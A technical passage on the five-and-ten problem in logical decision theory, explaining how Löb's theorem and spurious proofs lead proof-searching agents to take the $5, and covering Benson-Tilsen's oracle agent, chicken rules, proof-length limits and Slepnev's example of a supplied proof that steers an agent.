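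Demski agreed that the program does not calculate a maximum incorrectly. To maximise, an agent needs a function that assigns a score to each action, but this agent has none and has to work out for itself what each action leads to. He criticised the program because an agent is supposed to do well, and this one takes $5 when it could have $10. Someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs might write such a program by accident, and Demski added that something like it "was seriously proposed at some point". The program is also a poor description of how people reason when choosing between two bills.

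Televan is right that the machine works as written, but the puzzle is about the difference between what the code does and what its author would have intended. A rule that reads as "take the $10 unless the $5 is provably better" has the same effect as "take the $5".

This effect is also not as easy to read off the code as Televan suggested. Televan listed combinations of x, y, A and U that fit the program, found one with x greater than y, and concluded that the agent outputs 5. But the agent acts on sentences it can prove, and a sentence can fit the program without being provable. The agent takes the $10 in three of the four combinations on Televan's list, and Löb's theorem rules out those three.

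Televan also described how a person handles such cases. Choosing between options worth 10 and 0, Televan imagines taking the second and getting nothing, and doesn't notice that someone determined to get the most would never take it. Televan called this being "selectively blind" to certain details. Noticing that fact would make the imagined case contradictory. Demski thought many people would recognise the description, and said the problem is to formalise this blindness so that it reliably gives good results. Drescher had run into the same difficulty in 2009 when he asked which facts an agent should set aside while evaluating an action. Demski noted that an agent that ignored its own source code entirely would have no trouble with the two bills, but the aim was to manage without drawing that line between the agent and its environment.

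### Why the same argument fails for the $10

If Löb's theorem can make the agent take the $5, it is natural to ask why it can't equally well make the agent take the $10. Several readers of *Decision Theory* asked this, and one of them, Eigil Rischel, concluded at first that the agent's formal system must be inconsistent. Let Q be the opposite of P:

Q: "A=5 → U=0 and A=10 → U=10"

The mirror argument would run as follows:

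1. □Q → A=10.
2. A=10 → U=10, from the world program.
3. A=10 → (A=5 → U=0), because the agent has only one output and a false first part makes an implication true.
4. A=10 → Q, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □Q → Q, from lines 1 and 4.
6. Q, by Löb's theorem, and therefore A=10.

Together with the earlier derivation, this would make PA prove both A=5 and A=10. Lines 2, 3 and 4 are sound, but the agent's code doesn't support line 1. Although a proof of P makes the agent output 5, a proof of Q doesn't make it do anything. The agent outputs 10 only if none of the three sentences with x greater than y has a proof. To establish line 1, PA would have to prove that if Q has a proof, those three sentences have none.

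The agent's construction guarantees that if "5 is best" is provable, then 5 is the only possible action. The commenter Gurkenglas told Rischel that nobody could build an agent that also had the same guarantee for 10, because 5 and 10 would then each be the only possible action, which is false in any formal system.

Rischel then located the gap. The obvious argument for line 1 starts by supposing that Q has a proof. Q implies that taking the $5 yields 0, while the world program implies that it yields 5, so PA proves that the agent does not take the $5. Suppose that one of the three sentences also has a proof. Then the agent outputs 5, and PA can prove that it does by checking the proof, so PA proves a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, a proof of Q rules out proofs of the three sentences, and the agent outputs 10.

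The argument is correct, but it assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency. The argument therefore lets PA prove "if PA is consistent, then □Q → A=10", but Löb's theorem requires "□Q → Q" without any condition.

A cleverer argument would not prove the missing line, "□Q → A=10", in PA either. PA proves A=5, so if it also proved this line, it would prove that Q has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so PA would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent. The line is still true. The agent takes the $5 and gets 5, so Q is false. A sound system therefore has no proof of Q, which makes "□Q → A=10" vacuously true.

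The same reasoning applies to "A=10" itself. If the agent outputs 10, then three particular sentences have no proofs, so PA is consistent. PA can prove this implication, so it can never prove that the agent takes the $10, however much the bill is worth. In Rischel's summary, the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that 5 is optimal and takes the $10 if it fails to find one. PA can't prove that the search fails, even though failing to find a proof sounds easier than finding one.

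*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) warns against confusing three claims involved here: that a sentence has no proof, that its negation has a proof, and that the system proves the sentence has no proof. In a sound system, the second and third each imply the first, but the first does not generally imply either of them.

This difficulty forces PrudentBot, another program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, to use a stronger system. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent itself searches for proofs, PrudentBot must prove that this search fails, which PA can't do without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore does this check in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. Switching to PA+1 wouldn't help the agent with the two bills. Its rule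 would then refer to proofs in PA+1, so the derivation of P would go through as before, and the mirror argument would need the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove.

Another commenter, Jozdien, asked where the asymmetry comes from if it isn't in the payoffs. Demski answered that it has to come from the agent's source code, and that reversing the code would make the agent take the $10. The reversed agent takes the $5 by default and takes the $10 if it finds a proof with y greater than x. The natural proof of "A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=10" passes this test without Löb's theorem, so the agent takes the $10. Both versions take the bill that is not their default, so if a designer makes the better bill the default, as seems prudent, the agent takes the worse one.

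Demski and Garrabrant admit in *Embedded Agency* that they "slightly cheated" by building in this asymmetry. If an agent treats both bills alike, its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

### Machine-checked versions

The argument depends on distinguishing what PA proves, what PA proves about its own proofs, and what is true. The mirror argument shows how easily a plausible but invalid step can slip in. Formalizing the derivation in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, would settle any remaining doubt. Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked version of the five-and-ten derivation, but several people have published them for the theorems it uses.

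The 2016 preprint *Löb's Theorem* contains several versions of the theorem in the proof assistant Agda. The shortest, at twelve lines, shows only that adding Löb's theorem as a rule to a suitable formal system does not make the system inconsistent. A longer version, at about a hundred lines, derives the theorem from the assumption that a program can refer to its own text. According to a footnote, the paper uses "if" in the logical sense, not the counterfactual one. The logical sense makes line 4 of the derivation valid.

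Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, an unrelated work with the same title, proved the theorem in another proof assistant, Isabelle, starting from Lawrence Paulson's formalisation of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which uses a theory of finite sets instead of arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, work entirely in arithmetic, using the proof assistant Lean 4. They derive Löb's theorem from the diagonal lemma and the same three conditions on □ that the textbook proof uses, then show that provability in arithmetic satisfies all three, including C3, which is tedious to prove on paper. They also prove Gödel's second theorem for every consistent theory that contains a modest fragment of PA and whose axioms a program can recognise. This covers PA, so the step that makes the agent take the $5 and the step that blocks the mirror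 argument both now have machine-checked proofs. Only the first six lines of the derivation, which concern two programs of a few lines each, remain unchecked.

Duclaux and colleagues come closest to checking the whole pattern. They extend Saitou and Noguchi's Lean library to programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and act on the proofs they find about each other. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines, mostly written by AI agents over two months, and Lean checks every theorem in it. The programs search only for proofs up to a fixed length. They credit an earlier Lean project by Berns, ModalAgents (2026), with covering programs whose search has no limit, as the derivation above assumes.

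Two of Duclaux and colleagues' programs are the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", defects by default and cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. CupodBot cooperates by default and defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Once the length limit on proofs is large enough, each program does the opposite of its default against a copy of itself, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects.

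| Program | Default | A proof that changes its action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against its copy | Defect | The other cooperates | Cooperates |
| CupodBot against its copy | Cooperate | The other defects | Defects |
| Demski and Garrabrant's agent | Take the $10 | The $5 yields more | Takes the $5 |
| The same agent with the bills exchanged | Take the $5 | The $10 yields more | Takes the $10 |

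In the first three rows, a proof that the program will abandon its default would lead it to abandon the default, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. In the fourth row the natural proof is enough.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that the first two rows are the same result with the two actions swapped. If "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped everywhere in two programs, including in the statements they search for, the actions they play against each other are swapped too. This holds because their formal system treats the names of the two actions alike, so swapping the names turns any proof into another proof of the same length. These programs never mention payoffs. The agent choosing between the two bills compares them, but the Löbian part of its reasoning uses payoffs only to establish that 5 is more than 0.

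When DupocBot meets CupodBot, both keep their defaults, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This had been an open problem, and swapping the two actions settles it by showing that the programs must act differently. DupocBot cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves nothing false. A Löbian argument for mutual cooperation fails at the same point as the mirror argument for the $10. It would have to show that if CupodBot provably cooperates, then CupodBot cooperates. But CupodBot cooperates only when its search for a proof that DupocBot defects fails, and DupocBot would need to prove that failure.

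## When the order in which values are tried decides the choice

Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5 because its code acts on a proof that favours the $5 but has no instruction for a proof that favours the $10. The obvious correction is an agent that treats the two bills alike. It searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "A=5 → U=x and A=10 → U=y" where x and y differ, stops at the first one it finds, and takes the bill with the higher value.

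In the same reply to Jozdien, Demski argued that this agent still favours one of the bills. Its code has no visible asymmetry, but it has to search in some order. If it first proves that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0, it takes the $5, and the sentence it proved is true. If it first proves that the $5 yields 0 and the $10 yields 10, it takes the $10, and that sentence is true instead. PA cannot prove both sentences, and the search order determines which one it proves.

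Demski added that people who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a static collection to search, and don't ask whether the search order affects which theorems are true. For most theorems it doesn't, but these theorems are about the program that does the searching. A designer could easily pick a theorem prover that happens to favour the $5 and never notice.

It is harder to work out which orders favour which bill. In 2011 a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed using the lengths of proofs to tell silly implications from serious ones. The reply was that tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat such a test. Any proof that an agent behaves correctly would then depend on the exact order in which it searches proofs, and "we have no idea how to talk formally about such things". Benson-Tilsen's 2014 model avoids this difficulty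 because its agent puts a list of questions to a provability oracle, so only the order of the questions matters.

### An agent with a list of questions

The agent can take any of the actions a₁ to aₙ. If it takes aᵢ, it receives the true value uᵢ, and this payoff depends only on the agent's output. The world must also be transparent, meaning that for each action PA proves the correct action implication, "A=aᵢ → U=uᵢ". The choice between the two bills meets this condition, because the natural proofs are short and use only the world program.

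Under the first-value rule, each action has its own list of the possible utilities. For each action, the agent asks the oracle about these utilities in order and stores the first one that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility, choosing the highest-numbered action if there is a tie.

The lists may be infinitely long, but the true value is somewhere on each list and PA proves the implication that contains it, so the agent eventually finds a provable implication for every action. The agent has no default action, and its code treats the actions differently only in the order of the lists and in the rule for ties.

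Before he defines this agent formally, Benson-Tilsen goes through the Löbian argument in outline. He puts an asterisk beside two of the steps:

1. PA proves "A=5 → U=5".
2. (\*) PA proves that the agent finds the proof of "A=5 → U=5".
3. PA proves that if □(A=5), then □(A≠10), and therefore □(A=10 → U=0).
4. (\*) PA proves that if □(A=5), then the agent finds the proof of "A=10 → U=0".
5. So PA proves that if □(A=5), then the agent compares 5 with 0 and A=5.
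6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A=5.

Both starred steps assume that if a proof exists, the agent finds it. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objected to this inference. If PA proves "A≠10", it also proves every value for taking the $10, and the agent keeps whichever value it reaches first. The fourth step therefore requires the agent to know that a proof of the value 0 would come before a proof of any other value for the $10.

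The starred steps can't hold for every agent. If they did, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove A=10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it seems dangerous for an agent to know the order in which it would find proofs if they existed.

An agent that asks an oracle a list of questions does know this, because the oracle immediately tells it whether each statement it asks about has a proof. The order of the questions is part of the agent's code, so PA can reason about it. If the list for the $5 starts with 5, the first question gets a yes, which gives step 2. If the list for the $10 starts with 0, then under the supposition in step 4 its first question also gets a yes, and the agent stores 0. PA can prove both, so the agent takes the $5. If the list for the $10 starts with 10, step 4 is false, because the agent would store 10 instead.

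### Each action has only two possible stored values

Benson-Tilsen proves that for each action the agent stores either the true value or the first value on its list, here called the first-tried value. The other values on the list are irrelevant.

Take an action a with true value u and first-tried value f, and suppose that the agent stores some value v other than u.

1. The agent stored v, so PA proves "A=a → U=v".
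2. The world is transparent, so PA also proves "A=a → U=u".
3. U cannot equal both u and v, so PA proves "A≠a".
4. PA therefore proves every implication that begins with "A=a", including "A=a → U=f".
5. The agent's first question about a was whether PA proves "A=a → U=f". The answer was yes, so the agent stored f, and v is f.

PA can carry out this argument for any particular action, which matters because the agent reasons in PA. The argument also implies that the order of the values after the first makes no difference, so an agent that tries 0, 5, 10 behaves exactly like one that tries 0, 10, 5.

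As with Slepnev's 2010 agent, the stored value for the action the agent takes is always true, so only a rejected action can have a false stored value.

### Which action the agent takes

The true values and the first-tried values are enough to predict the agent's choice. To state the rule, say that one action's value beats another's if it is higher, or if the two are equal and the rule for ties favours the first action. Three definitions follow:

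- Action a is *above* action b if the true value of a beats the true value of b.
- Action a *dominates* action b if the true value of a and the first-tried value of a both beat the first-tried value of b.
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

Dominance compares a value that may be real with one that may be arbitrary because of a short Löbian argument. Let a dominate b, and suppose that PA proves "A≠b". Then PA proves every implication about b, so the agent stores the first-tried value for b. For a it stores either the true value or the first-tried value, and both are higher than what it stored for b, so the agent does not take b. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if □(A≠b), then A≠b", and by Löb's theorem it proves "A≠b".

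So the agent never takes an action that another action dominates. The argument does not use the true value of b, which could be any amount.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem states that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. Let a be the action the agent takes. The argument above shows that no other action dominates a. We still need to show that a dominates every action above it. Let b be one of these actions.

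1. The agent took a, so it stored the true value for a.
2. It cannot have stored the true value for b, because that would have beaten the value for a. So it stored the first-tried value for b, and the true value of a beats it.
3. Suppose that the first-tried value of a did not beat the first-tried value of b. PA can verify that the agent stores the first-tried value for b. If PA also proved "A≠a", the agent would store the first-tried value for a, which loses to the value for b, and the agent would not take a.
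4. PA would then prove "if □(A≠a), then A≠a", and by Löb's theorem it would prove "A≠a". But the agent takes a, and PA proves only true statements.
5. So the first-tried value of a does beat the first-tried value of b. Together with line 2, this means that a dominates b.

The action the agent takes is therefore safe, and no other action b is. If b is above a, then a dominates b from below, which makes b unsafe. If b is below a, then b is safe only if it dominates a, which it doesn't.

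Benson-Tilsen also gives a quick way to find the safe action. The method compares two actions and keeps the one with the higher true value, unless the other dominates it. It then compares the winner with the next action, and so on through the set once. The order of the comparisons doesn't affect the result. The agent needs an oracle that nobody could build, but a person can predict its choice by hand from two numbers for each action.

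Suppose a $1 bill lies beside the $5 and $10 bills, and the possible utilities are 0, 1, 5 and 10. The agent tries 1 first for the $1 bill and 0 first for the others. It stores 0 for both the $5 and the $10, so the $1 bill dominates them and the agent takes the $1. If it instead tries 5 first for the $5 bill and keeps the other orders the same, the $1 bill no longer dominates the $5 bill, and the $5 bill wins that comparison. The $5 bill also dominates the $10 bill, so the agent takes the $5.

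### All nine cases for the two bills

If the only options are the $5 and the $10, and the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, there are nine pairs of first-tried values. If ties go to the $10, as they do when it is the higher-numbered action, the agent takes the $5 only if the $5 dominates the $10, because the $10 has the higher true value. This happens exactly when the first-tried value for the $10 is below both 5 and the first-tried value for the $5.

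The table lists the first-tried values and the stored values as pairs, with the $5 bill's value first. The last column gives the choice if the agent instead breaks ties in favor of the $5 bill.

| First-tried values ($5, $10) | Stored values, ties to $10 | Choice, ties to $10 | Choice, ties to $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 10) | $10 | $5 |
| (0, 5) | (0, 10) | $10 | $10 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | $10 | $10 |
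| (5, 0) | (5, 0) | $5 | $5 |
| (5, 5) | (5, 10) | $10 | $5 |
| (5, 10) | (5, 10) | $10 | $10 |
| (10, 0) | (5, 0) | $5 | $5 |
| (10, 5) | (5, 10) | $10 | $5 |
| (10, 10) | (10, 10) | $10 | $10 |

The starred argument describes the pair (5, 0). With (10, 0), PA can't prove in advance which value the agent stores for the $5, but the choice is the same for either value. If "A≠10" is provable, the agent stores 0 for the $10 and either 10 or 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "A≠10". The agent therefore takes the $5, and the value it stores for the $5 is 5, since the stored value must be true.

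With the pair (0, 0), the agent correctly takes the $10, but it relies on a spurious proof about the $5. Suppose that PA proves "A≠5". Then PA also proves "A=5 → U=0", which is the first statement the agent checks for the $5, so the agent stores 0. For the $10 it stores either 10, which is higher, or 0, which ties, and ties go to the $10. Either way it takes the $10, so "A≠5" is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A≠5", and the agent therefore proves "A=5 → U=0". This proof is spurious because the implication holds only because the agent doesn't take the $5, but it is harmless because it undervalues the worse bill.

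These agents get the better bill only because it happens to be the $10. The argument's only assumption about what the bills are worth is that nothing is worth less than 0. If the "$5" bill were worth $1,000,000 and the agent still tried 0 first, PA would still prove "A≠5" and the agent would still take the $10. The same is true of (0, 5) and (0, 10).

Breaking ties in favour of the $5 reverses the choice for (0, 0). The argument then applies with the bills swapped. If PA proves "A≠10", the agent stores 0 for the $10 and at least 0 for the $5, so it takes the $5. An agent that tries 0, 5, 10 in order for both bills thus takes the $5 only if its rule for ties favours the $5. The rule also changes the outcome for (5, 5) and (10, 5). With either pair, an agent that breaks ties in favour of the $5 stores 5 for both bills and takes the $5. The statement it spuriously proves, "A=10 → U=5", does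 not even look absurd.

The agent takes the $5 in two of the nine cases if it breaks ties in favor of the $10, and in five if it breaks them in favor of the $5.

When ties go to the $10, (10, 5) is the only case in which the agent takes the $10 but PA cannot prove that it does, even though the agent stores the true value for both bills. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would store 10 for the $5 and 5 for the $10, and take the $5. "A=10" therefore implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. In the other six cases that end with the $10, PA does prove "A=10". It then proves every implication about the $5, true or false, so the agent stores whichever value it tries first for that bill.

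### Trying the highest value first

Seven of the nine pairs get the $10 when ties go to the $10, but a designer who already knew what each bill was worth would not need the agent, so the lists should work whatever the actions are worth. Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that the lists guarantee this only if the agent tries the highest possible utility first for every action. If there is no highest possible utility, the agent must start with a symbol ∞ that counts as greater than every number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) describes this as the "only way to guarantee optimal behavior for this class of simple agents".

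Starting with ∞ works because no true value exceeds ∞, so no action dominates any other, and the safe action is the one with the highest true value. If PA proved "A≠10", it would also prove "A=10 → U=∞", and the agent would store ∞ for the $10. It would then take some action for which it had stored ∞. But the stored value for the action it takes must be true, and U is never ∞. So PA does not prove "A≠10" for any such agent, and the same argument shows that it does not prove "A≠5". The agent therefore stores only the natural values.

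Since U is never ∞, PA proves "A=10 → U=∞" exactly when it proves "A≠10". An agent that tries ∞ first therefore checks whether it can prove that it won't take an action, and takes the action if so. Nesov had proposed making this an explicit rule, called the chicken rule, and Slepnev's 2011 agent begins with it.

For the other half of the corollary, let b be the action with the lowest first-tried value, and suppose some possible utility y is higher than that value. Let another action, a, be worth y. Then a dominates b, because both y and the first-tried value of a are higher than the first-tried value of b. The agent never takes b, although b may be worth far more than y. So the lowest first-tried value, and therefore every first-tried value, has to be at least as high as every possible utility. Benson-Tilsen regards this as slight evidence that an agent which knows every logical consequence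 of its beliefs may have to keep itself ignorant of its own choice.

This half of the proof needs b to be worth more than y, which is not always possible. When the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10 and ties go to the $10, there is one exception. With the pair (10, 5), the agent also gets the best available payoff, whatever the two bills are worth. The first bill dominates the second only if the first is worth 10, and in that case the agent loses nothing by taking it. Each of the remaining seven pairs fails for some assignment of values. Even (5, 10), where the agent tries the correct value of each bill first, fails if the bills are worth 10 and 5 instead. When there is no highest possible utility, the exception disappears and the corollary holds as stated.

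Later in 2014, Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* presented the same idea in a different form, with an agent that uses the highest-value rule and an oracle to choose among a finite number of ranked outcomes. Slepnev remarked in the comments that this version no longer had the chicken rule, and that he couldn't remember why the earlier one had needed it. Fallenstein's explanation, which is probably right, was that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility per action, so it could stop at a bad one. An agent that considers all the provable outcomes doesn't need the chicken rule because, as Demski noted, it will already favor any action that it can prove it won't take.

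Slepnev at first described spurious implications as unprovable for this agent. Fallenstein gave a counterexample, which is the (10, 10) case in the table. There are two actions and two outcomes, and the agent prefers the $10 when there is a tie. Because it provably takes the $10, it provably does not take the $5, so it proves "A=5 → U=10" alongside the correct "A=5 → U=5". The false value for the $5 ties with the true value for the $10, so the agent still takes the $10. Fallenstein's corrected claim was that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or proves no spurious implications. Another commenter concluded that an agent's designer only has to eliminate "the malignant ones".

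Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015) gives a short proof of this for an agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action. PA then also proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent's search ends at that outcome, and the agent takes whichever action it has just proved to lead there. Because PA is sound, the agent does get the best outcome. Spurious proofs can therefore exist only when the agent has nothing better to gain.

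The guarantee applies to the best outcome on the list, even if no action can produce it. If the list for the two bills includes 20, which neither bill pays, the agent can't get the best outcome, so PA proves nothing spurious about either bill. The agent looks for a proof that either bill yields 20, finds none, then does the same for 10 and takes the $10. Adding an unattainable value to the top of the list removes even the harmless spurious proofs.

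All of this relies on the oracle being able to tell when a statement has no proof. To move from 20 to 10, the agent has to learn that PA proves neither "A=5 → U=20" nor "A=10 → U=20", and searching through proofs can never establish that. An ordinary program can only stop searching at some point and try the next value, and what it has found by then depends on how long the proofs are.

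## Short proofs, long proofs and proofs supplied by others

An agent without an oracle can act only on proofs that it finds by searching up to some length or that another program supplies. The LessWrong contributor orthonormal raised a worry about outside influence while discussing a tournament in which programs read each other's source code before they play. To choose well, an agent has to reason about its opponent's program, so the opponent's author might plant something in the code that quickly leads the agent's search to "if I do anything other than a, I lose 1,000". If the agent then does a, the implication is vacuously true. Nesov doubted at first that anyone could write such code, because a proof about how the agent reacts to that very proof would seem to have to be longer than itself.

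Slepnev (2012) got round this difficulty in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which describes a concrete agent that takes the worse option because another program gives it a valid proof.

### A proof handed to the agent

Slepnev's agent receives a proof P as input and checks it. If P is a valid proof that some action is the best available, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it decides by some other method. This looks safe, because checking a proof is mechanical and the agent doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it.

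To establish that action a is best, P has to end in a statement such as "A(P)=a → U=u, and A(P)≠a → U≤u", where A(P) is the agent's output when it receives P. No such P exists, because its last line would have to contain the full text of P and more besides. Slepnev's solution is a form of quining. A short program, Q, generates the proof, and the statement refers to Q instead of quoting the proof. With the two bills as the actions, the programs are:

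```
U():
    if A(Q()) is 5:  return 5
    otherwise:       return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof of a statement of the form
        "A(Q())=a → U=u, and A(Q())≠a → U≤u":  return a
    otherwise:  decide in some other way
```

Let A again stand for the agent's output, which here is A(Q()). The statement that Q tries to prove is:

X: "A=5 → U=5, and A≠5 → U≤5"

Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of X, and then returns it. X mentions Q and Q mentions X, which quining allows. The argument then runs as follows:

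1. If X has a proof, Q returns a proof of X, because Q goes through every proof and stops only at one of X.
2. If Q returns a proof of X, the agent outputs 5, because X has the form that the agent checks for, with a=5.
3. If the agent outputs 5, X is true. The world program pays 5, and "A≠5 → U≤5" has a false first part.
4. So □X → X, and PA can prove this from the text of the programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

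Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent confirms that it is valid and takes the $5. Neither program needs an oracle. Q would run forever if X had no proof, but X has one.

The agent's other method of deciding makes no difference. Even if it were a flawless method that always picks the $10, the agent would never get to use it. The same five steps also work for actions other than taking the $5. For any action that pays u, someone can write a version of Q that searches for a proof that this action pays u and every other action pays at most u. So whoever writes Q chooses the agent's action. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't safely use just any source of valid mathematical arguments, since valid arguments can lead it to any action.

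Nesov commented on the post that Q is dangerous because it accepts only a proof of X, ignoring natural proofs, and the agent acts on whatever Q returns. An ordinary proof search would stop at a proof favouring either bill, so line 1 would fail. Demski and Garrabrant's agent ignores proofs that favour the $10, so it has the same defect in its own code and can go wrong without Q.

Q is very slow because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev wondered whether a program could write the self-referential proof directly, perhaps by following the steps of Löb's theorem, and reported that he had tried this and failed. The commenter gRR sketched a Q that returns three pieces joined together: a proof that X is true if Q's output is a valid proof of X, a proof that Q's output is a valid proof of X, and X itself. The second piece is the hard part, because it has to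 prove the validity of a text that includes it. The discussion never settled whether anyone can write it.

### Trying short proofs first

Now suppose the agent searches for proofs itself. It checks all possible proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best, in the same sense as before. With the two bills, it takes the $10. The natural proof for the $10 needs only the world program, which gives U=10 if A=10 and U=5 otherwise.

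A proof of X is harder to find. The world program pays 10 if the agent doesn't take the $5, so the proof can't derive "A≠5 → U≤5" from the payoffs. It has to show that the agent takes the $5, which requires it to describe the agent's search procedure, encode proofs as numbers and use Löb's argument. The natural proof is much shorter, so the agent finds it first and takes the $10. X is therefore false and has no proof of any length.

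This reasoning depends on the search order. Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) gives an extreme case in which a sound formal system leads the agent to a bad choice. In Newcomb's problem, a contrived system could list "A=1 → U=0" and "A=2 → U=1,000" first. An agent that read the list from the top would take both boxes, which would make both statements true. Listing proofs by length seems far less contrived, but the world program can affect the lengths.

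Slepnev showed how with a small change to the world:

```
U():
    if A is 5:  return 5
    otherwise:  carry out a long computation, then return 10
```

The $10 bill is still worth $10, but to prove "A=10 → U=10", the agent now has to show that the computation ends, which may mean reproducing it step by step. (A loop that only counts to a billion wouldn't have this effect, since a short proof by induction shows that it ends.) Whoever writes the world program can therefore make the natural proof as long as they like. The spurious proof for the $5 stays about the same length because it never uses that branch of the program, just as the derivation for Demski and Garrabrant's agent never uses the value of the $10 bill.

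A designer could create this problem by accident. Slepnev gives the example of an agent that saves time by first considering the actions likely to have shorter proofs. Here, that makes the agent consider the $5 first, and while it looks only for a proof that the $5 is best, it works exactly like Q.

In another variant, the long computation returns 0 instead of 10. The $5 is now the better choice, and the agent takes it. But it may do so because of the spurious proof, which would lead it to take the $5 whatever the other branch paid. Someone who tested the agent only in this world would see it choose correctly and could miss the problem.

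In these examples the agent looks at the $5 first. It is less clear whether a world can mislead an agent that checks proofs strictly in order of length and accepts a proof for either bill. orthonormal asked this, and Slepnev said he didn't know. gRR then tried several times to write such a world. In one version, the world program first spends a long time searching for a proof of X, so any proof about the other action must be very long. Slepnev objected that "□X → X" doesn't follow from the code, because the agent might find a different proof first and act on that.

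gRR answered that a different proof could come first only if the formal system were unsound. But the agent's own system has to prove "□X → X", and it can't prove that it is sound, since that would imply its own consistency. gRR next changed the world so that it paid according to X whenever it found a proof of X. That made "□X → X" provable, but gRR noticed that it also changed the problem. The world now paid 5 for the first action and 0 for anything else, whichever agent was playing, so an agent that took the first action was choosing correctly. The last attempt used a world program that reasons in PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent. Slepnev questioned one of its steps, and the discussion ended there.

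### How far ahead the agent has to look

Two weeks before Slepnev's post, Nesov had described a way to protect an agent that searches proofs in order of length. Before it compares any actions, the agent checks every proof up to some length M and applies the chicken rule, taking any action it has proved it won't take. Because of the limit, a program can follow the rule without an oracle.

The question is how large M has to be. Nesov worked this out for Newcomb's problem, and the argument for the two bills is the same:

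1. Let L be a length that covers the natural proofs of "A=5 → U=5" and "A=10 → U=10". By the time the agent has checked every proof of length L, it has found both, and it can decide.
2. Suppose that a spurious proof of "A=10 → U=0" also has length L or less.
3. U can't be both 10 and 0. Joining the spurious proof to the natural one and adding a few lines therefore gives a proof of "A≠10". Its length is slightly more than 2L.
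4. If M covers that length, the agent finds this proof during its first check and takes the $10. "A≠10" is then a false theorem.
5. A sound system has no false theorems, so the spurious proof in line 2 does not exist.

Checking proofs up to a length slightly above 2L is thus enough to guarantee that the agent finds only the natural values before it decides. But the designer has to know L, and the agent has far more to check, since doubling the length squares the number of candidate texts. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 texts of 100 symbols and about 10^260 texts of 200.

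A commenter, endoself, pointed out that M is part of the agent's program, so raising it may lengthen the proofs about the agent and thus raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it doesn't in Newcomb's problem. The designer needs a value of L that remains an upper bound after M has been set to cover slightly more than 2L. This is easy for the two bills, because the natural proofs use only the payoffs, and a larger M adds only a few digits to the program they mention. It is harder when another program predicts the agent by analysing its code, because the natural proofs may then have to reason about the check itself, and each increase in M could make them longer.

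Slepnev's long computation also raises L. A check that was long enough for the plain world is no longer guaranteed to be enough once the $10 branch contains a million steps of computation, so the designer has to choose M for a particular world.

A limited check doesn't protect an agent that accepts proofs from Q, either. Suppose the agent makes its check up to M and then reads whatever proof Q returns. The check is finite, and in a sound system it never finds a proof that the agent won't take some action. PA can prove this by reproducing the whole check. That proof is enormous, but Q searches without any limit. PA can therefore still prove that if X has a proof, the agent outputs 5, and the rest of Slepnev's argument is unchanged.

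The agent can close this gap by accepting only proofs of at most L symbols, the same L that covers the natural proofs. X implies that U is at most 5 if the agent takes the $10. If X had a proof that short, combining it with the natural proof of "A=10 → U=10" would prove "A≠10" in slightly more than 2L symbols. The agent would find that proof in its first check and take the $10, contradicting what it proved. Hence X has no proof short enough for the agent to accept.

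### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

One objection to the five-and-ten problem is that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to real agents. The theorem concerns what a formal system can prove with proofs of any length, but a real agent stops searching at some limit, say a million symbols. The statements with proofs of at most a million symbols are not closed under deduction, because two of them may together imply a statement that takes longer to prove. According to this objection, the problem comes from imagining an agent with unlimited computing power.

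Löb's theorem still holds for PA because PA has no limit on proof length, though the agent may have one. The objection is right only in that the derivation for a limited agent needs a version of the theorem that tracks proof length.

DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none. Against its own copy, it cooperates once the length limit is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked computer science graduate students what it does in this case, and most guessed that it defects, even after a few minutes of discussion. The most common reason was that they expected the proof search to fail like a program that keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory.

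The mathematician Andrew Critch proved the theorem behind this result. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he recalled that several people had told him to expect limited agents to behave like unlimited ones, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was suspicious of the claim. Pavel Pudlák's earlier results on the lengths of proofs almost gave one, but a limited agent's program contains its own limit, so a proof about the agent has to mention a length that also restricts the proof. Critch (2016) dealt with this by treating the limit as a variable.

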